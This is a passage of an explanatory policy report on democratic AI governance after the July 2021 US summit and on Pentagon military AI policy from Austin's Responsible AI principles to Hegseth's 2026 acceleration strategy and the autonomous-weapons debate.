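The foreign speakers supported the general aim, each for a different reason. Geoană of NATO was interested in standards as a source of power. He said that when NATO sets a defence standard, it "almost automatically becomes the gold standard", so the alliance was finishing an AI strategy with principles of responsible use. He had lived half his life in communist Romania and did not believe that closed societies could outperform open ones that cooperated and dealt with their own weaknesses.

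Vestager told the summit that AI might serve "mass surveillance or social control", as in China, and warned against approaches that treat the individual as "a data-creating entity", according to NTD. She called the TTC a "vital step". Shinji Inoue, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, said it was critical to work out how to build democratic values into governments' own use of AI while respecting privacy and civil liberties.

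Cormann of the OECD said that standards "mean very little" unless people can use them. He described an online catalogue the OECD was preparing, where developers would find tools for detecting bias in AI systems.

Lambrinidis wanted democracies to set the standards before someone else did, but he was the most willing to criticise his own side. He said that not every division in European society came from Chinese or Russian disinformation. Asked about China's Belt and Road programme of foreign construction projects, he said many poor countries took Chinese money because they needed a bridge quickly. This supports Blinken's argument about offering an alternative, and suggests that the alternative had to include finance as well as principles.

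### The danger of two blocs

Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, raised the clearest objection at the summit. He said that South-East Asia had prospered for five decades because everyone used the same science, engineering and medicine. He feared that AI would bring "a fractured world without common rules", which would be tenser and poorer. According to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, he wanted a United Nations convention on AI, like those on climate change and the law of the sea. Singapore had an obvious interest in common rules, because China was its largest trading partner and American investment in its region was heavy.

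Lambrinidis had a similar worry from inside the alliance. Dozens of countries were neither authoritarian nor members of the Western groups, he said, and it would be "a fatal mistake" to leave them out of the debate. The summit's tone did not help bring these countries in. *US Says "Democracy Is Under Threat" at New Technology Meeting*, Kim's report for South Korea's Asia Economy, described Blinken's speech as a strong message of containment against China. China later raised the same objection in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed ideological lines and exclusive groups in AI. That position had some appeal for governments that the Americans had not invited.

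A UN convention would have been slow to agree. Countries took nine years to negotiate the one on the law of the sea, and the United States has never ratified it. A new convention would also have needed the consent of the governments whose surveillance Blinken was condemning.

Wider agreement on general principles seemed possible in 2021. Cormann noted that the OECD's 2019 AI principles had become the basis for those of the G20, which includes China and Russia. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the Biden administration and co-sponsored by China that, according to Government Technology, called on states to avoid AI systems that endanger human rights. China still kept its surveillance network, so such widely accepted texts may not change how states behave.

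The administration also adopted a new term, "digital solidarity", in its 2024 strategy. Adam Segal, a former adviser at the cyber bureau, says in CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity* that it was meant to cover more than alliances. This answered Balakrishnan better than anything the American speakers said in July 2021, but the objection has outlasted it. In Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, the Japanese politician Taira argues that if only the West tightens its rules, the result will be imbalance rather than safety, and that China has to take part.

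### Europe's law and America's guidance

The talk of shared values also made the United States and Europe look closer than they were. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed a binding law that would ban some uses of AI and impose legal duties on the makers of many others. The United States had no general AI law, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology was starting work on a voluntary framework for managing risk. Lambrinidis understated the European proposal when he described it to his American audience as "very limited" and "very non-regulatory in many ways".

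Raimondo had answered the point on her June panel with Vestager, saying that what the two sides shared "vastly overshadows our disagreements" and that both favoured a risk-based approach. She was right about the values, but two governments can agree that a hiring program must not discriminate and still disagree about whether to fine its maker, which is the question companies care about most.

The TTC worked around this difference. Its members agreed on common terms and a joint plan for measuring AI risks, which committed neither side to new law. At a TTC meeting in 2023, Vestager pushed for a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies and promised a draft "within the next weeks", according to IAPP's *Vestager seeks expedited path to AI code of conduct*. The G7 adopted a voluntary code that October. In a joint article in July 2023, Blinken and Raimondo argued for international work on AI and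 named the TTC alongside a coming British summit and the UN, as Akin Gump's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023) noted. The EU's AI law came into force in August 2024, but Congress passed no comparable law.

The council's ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, their last meeting under Biden. In 2025, Trump's officials dealt with the EU mainly through tariff talks. In a later commentary, however, Vestager called the TTC an early example of this kind of partnership and said the EU had set up similar ones with India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

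### Rules without Washington

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise to build a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared technical standards, and to warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training. The text mentions loss of control over AI systems, a danger the officials hardly discussed in their 2021 speeches.

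The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. Its list of countries is probably more reliable, since the Netherlands signed. The three additional countries include Britain and Japan, two of the partners Sullivan had listed in 2021.

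OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, so some of the most important American developers have accepted commitments that their own government has not. The commitments are loose and set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Still, the declaration is an attempt by democracies to agree on rules for AI, which Raimondo had asked for, and the United States is not part of it.

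Washington has kept the supply-chain part of the alliance policy. In the same month it agreed with other governments to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report, counts eight partners. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* counts nine in what appears to be the same agreement, and reports that it sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Sullivan would have recognised another small arrangement for a particular purpose, but this one is meant to guard the technology rather than to agree on how people may use it.

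## Military use of AI

Austin's department would use the technology Sullivan wanted to develop and would have to follow any military norms Blinken negotiated. In his speech (DVIDS, *Austin Speaks at AI Technology Summit*, 2021), he argued mainly that the Pentagon had to adopt AI much faster to deter China, and that it could do so without cutting corners on safety or ethics. His support for the second claim was a 17-month-old set of principles and a plan for applying them that his staff had not yet finished.

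### Why the Pentagon wanted AI

Austin said that China's leaders intended to be "globally dominant in AI by the year 2030". The Chinese government's 2017 plan is a little more modest, aiming for the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by then. Austin added that Beijing already talked about using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, according to the Pentagon's news report on the speech, *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development* (Lopez, 2021). VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence* mentioned recent US intelligence assessments that described "a more level playing field", with China doing the most to close the gap.

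Austin's approach was "integrated deterrence". Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an attack would fail or lead to unacceptable losses. The technology news site MeriTalk quoted Austin as saying that integrated deterrence meant working closely with allies, using some existing capabilities differently, finding new ways to carry out familiar tasks, and investing in advanced capabilities for every domain of a possible war. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any defence policy. AI's role was more specific. It would help commanders decide faster and connect forces that had traditionally worked apart.

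Austin said AI could help in all four areas of the Joint Warfighting Concept, a plan he had approved that spring for how the services would fight together. Joint fires means coordinating strikes by different services, and software could match each target to the unit best placed to hit it. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a project to link sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, which would produce far more data than human analysts could read. Contested logistics means supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines, and information advantage means understanding a situation sooner and better than the opponent.

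Austin gave three less warlike examples. Project Salus, which the department began with the National Guard in March 2020, used software to look for patterns in pandemic data and predict shortages of water, medicine and other supplies. Pathfinder combines data from military, commercial and government sensors in real time to detect threats in the air. By comparing data from several sensors, an algorithm may recognise an object that one sensor detects only faintly. The AI and Data Acceleration initiative would send data specialists to the military's major commands to make their operational data usable. Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, had announced the initiative three weeks earlier in a speech in which she said that bringing in AI was "about trust" (Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021)).

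None of these is a weapon. Austin said that Beijing wanted autonomous weapons, but the press accounts do not record him describing any American ones.

### The figures

The department had more than 600 AI efforts under way, which Austin called "significantly more than just a year ago". The total gives little idea of scale, since a supply forecast and a missile-warning system each count as one, and it is hard to compare with later totals. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence* reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI, while Austin's "efforts" seem to have included research projects, so the lower number does not mean that the Pentagon was doing less.

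More than 60 programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the department's riskier research, used AI. Some looked for security holes in software and patched them. Austin also cited the department's request to Congress for $112 billion in research and development for fiscal 2022, its largest ever. Federal News Network reported that about a quarter of the money would go to emerging technologies, a category much wider than AI. On the day of the summit, the House Appropriations Committee approved slightly less, $110.4 billion.

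Reports differ on who was to get the last sum, nearly $1.5 billion over five years. MeriTalk wrote that it would pay for AI projects at DARPA. Federal News Network, FedScoop's *Austin commits to $1.5B for DOD’s Joint AI Center* and the newsletter of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, all said it was for the JAIC, and they are almost certainly right. The amount fits the JAIC's budget, which would have risen from around $200 million a year, according to FedScoop, to about $300 million. DARPA had already started its own $2 billion AI programme in 2018. Even the larger JAIC budget would have been less than 0.3% of the research request, and Congress still had to approve it.

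### Recruits, laptops and contracts

Austin acknowledged obstacles inside his department. In remarks quoted by Breaking Defense, he said that some troops had the latest personal technology at home but spent the workday on "virtually obsolete laptops", and that many new graduates and PhDs "would never think about a career in the department". He wanted new career paths and incentives, and technology skills in basic training.

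He also complained of a "sluggish pace of acquisition" and said that adopting AI was not like "procuring a better tank". Unlike a tank, which does much the same job ten years after delivery, an AI system can become unreliable once conditions differ from its training data, so the army has to keep paying for tests and updates. One remedy was the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a fund set up in June 2021 to help promising technology cross the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a regular military purchase.

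Austin blamed part of the delay on a "culture of risk aversion", but in the same speech he promised not to cut corners on safety. Both positions are reasonable, but an official deciding whether to test a system for another three months could cite the speech to support either choice.

### What the five principles require

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for AI that it develops and uses under five ethical principles. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department, drafted the principles over 15 months, and the department adopted them in February 2020, during Trump's first term (Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Hicks reaffirmed them in a memorandum of 26 May 2021 (Department of Defense, 2021). The memorandum applies them to all the department's AI "of any scale", from office software to autonomous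 weapons.

The first principle, "responsible", requires staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain answerable for what the AI does, so an officer cannot blame an algorithm for a bad strike. "Equitable" requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, for instance in a recognition system that makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

"Traceable" means that the people involved understand how a system works and how its developers built it, and that auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. Understanding the system is harder than providing the records, because even the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

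The "reliable" principle requires each system to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and requires the department to test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. This requirement suits Pathfinder, which has one purpose, but is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which staff may ask to do almost anything.

The fifth principle, "governable", requires engineers to design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Austin promised that the military would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that was not behaving as intended.

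Being able to switch off a system helps only if someone knows when to do it. A drone that flies the wrong way is easy to spot, but a target-recognition system that mistakes one civilian vehicle in fifty for a military one is harder to catch, because each mistake may look like bad luck until someone compares hundreds of cases. Jamming can cut the link to a weapon after launch, and commanders who depend on a system in battle may decide that a flawed one is better than none. The promise also covers only unintended behaviour, so it offers no protection when users want something wrong and the system does it.

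### Safety and speed

Austin's watchwords were "responsibility and results", and he did not believe "for a minute" that the Defense Department had to sacrifice one for the other. The best argument for this view is that soldiers will ignore or switch off a system they don't trust to work, however quickly it arrives, so careful testing can speed up real use. The same reason appears in the department's later plan for Responsible AI.

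The argument is stronger for a whole programme than for a single decision. Extra testing delays a system's delivery to troops, and Austin admitted that legal and ethical reviews of new technology "can take time". His officials also behaved as if there were a trade-off. *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military* (Losey, 2021) reports that they argued constraints on military AI might harm the country's ability to keep up with rivals. They would have had less reason to object if responsibility had no drawbacks.

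Austin could reply that careful engineering would not give rivals an advantage, while a ban on certain uses would. That distinction is fair, but the question then becomes which uses, if any, the Pentagon should give up.

### The dispute over weapons

Losey set out three objections. The five principles contained only general concepts, without specific rules for weapons. Senior officials had repeatedly refused to accept any restrictions on AI decision-making, even in lethal action. Critics said people would find it increasingly hard to monitor and override fast AI decisions. These worries predated the principles, as Human Rights Watch and other groups began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and the United Nations started considering a ban in 2013.

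The first objection was right about the principles but left out Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons, which dated from 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires them to be designed to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The department revised the directive in January 2023. The revision added the five principles, created a working group on autonomous weapons, and kept a requirement for senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* (Clark, 2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, told a Washington panel in June 2023 that a comprehensive set of policies governed the development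 and fielding of these systems. *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use* (Olay, 2024) reports that Hicks was still arguing in October 2024 that the department was a world leader in ethical military AI.

Most of the directive's rules for weapons developers concern procedure. It bans no type of weapon and, contrary to a common assumption, does not require a person to approve each attack. It leaves "appropriate" undefined so that the standard can vary with the weapon and the situation. The critics' second complaint therefore still holds, because officials had accepted more reviews but no absolute limits. The 2023 declaration on military AI took the same approach.

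Even the scope of the rules is disputed. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a critical gap, because no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Tan thought an update would be enough. But a weapon that falls outside the definition escapes the directive's special reviews, so developers have an incentive to call their products something else.

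The objection about speed is the hardest to answer, because speed was Austin's main reason for wanting AI. A crew defending a ship against a dozen incoming missiles may have only seconds to act. It can turn an automatic defence on and off, but it cannot check each shot. The off switch therefore offers little protection, and safety depends on the work engineers and testers did months earlier. The department needs enough staff and patience to test its systems properly, especially when people will have little time to intervene.

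### Partners

Austin also wanted American standards to spread. Officials from the department and 15 partner countries met several times a year in the AI Partnership for Defense, which the JAIC had started in September 2020. Austin expected the number of countries to "mushroom". The group had a practical purpose because American forces usually fight alongside others, and an ally whose lawyers forbid a system cannot easily share a command network that depends on it. Its members included Singapore, whose foreign minister warned the same summit about a world divided by technology. The defence officials in the group compared methods but did not negotiate limits on weapons.

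### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The department closed the JAIC in 2022, before it could spend Austin's $1.5 billion, and gave its work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary, as the NSCAI had wanted the JAIC to do. In August 2025 the department moved it under the research and engineering chief, which undid one of the commission's clearest successes.

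Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so in autumn 2026 the CDAO also became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website listed only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for intelligence and command. This is hard to reconcile with the first of the five principles, since people outside the department cannot hold an official responsible without knowing who that official is.

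### Speed first

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the word "accelerating" in its title. It called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" fighting force. Hegseth presented it in a speech at SpaceX, where he blamed consolidation in the defence industry for a "risk averse culture" and said, "That ends today", in the text that the War Department published. (This has been the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since 2025, although Congress has not changed the legal one.)

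Much of Hegseth's programme continued Austin's. Austin had wanted the department to use its data better, and Hegseth gave each service 30 days to submit a catalogue of what it held. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quoted Hegseth as calling data hoarding "a national security risk". The tools had changed far more than the complaints about data. Hegseth had already given staff a version of Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, through the website GenAI.mil, and planned to add other models.

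The main change was to the meaning of Responsible AI. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that the term meant using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The critics in 2021 had asked the Pentagon to restrict itself, but by 2026 some of the restrictions came from the companies that made the models, and the Pentagon was trying to remove them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The War Department later announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

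The department has a reasonable argument that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how to fight a war. But "lawful" is a weak standard where there is little law. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so the limits come mainly from the general laws of war and from directives that the department can rewrite.

The strategy also made the "objectivity" of models a main criterion for buying them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the department then issued guidance to its buyers in October, in support of Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This criterion overlaps only slightly with the "equitable" principle, because a chatbot can be politically neutral and still make more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

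On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, the highest level of headquarters for running operations. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

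### Do the principles still bind the department?

The department's five ethical principles formally still stand. GAO's report of 14 October 2026 still describes Responsible AI as the way the department carries them out, and does not list the principles among the January strategy's changes. However, they have never been law and rest on memoranda, which a secretary can replace with another memorandum.

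The Defense Department applies its guidelines for responsible AI unevenly. Hicks's memorandum had demanded a final plan within 150 days, by October 2021. The department published it in June 2022, with 64 lines of work, and left most of the execution to the individual services and agencies. GAO found that the forum where these bodies were supposed to settle problems had no defined roles or meeting schedule. Officials told GAO that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the guidelines, Eisner (2026) reported for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

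*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Austin warned in 2021 that the department could not attract enough skilled people. A shortage in this office is especially harmful because fast weapons depend on checks made in advance. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing problem and give the forum clear rules. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar AI problems.
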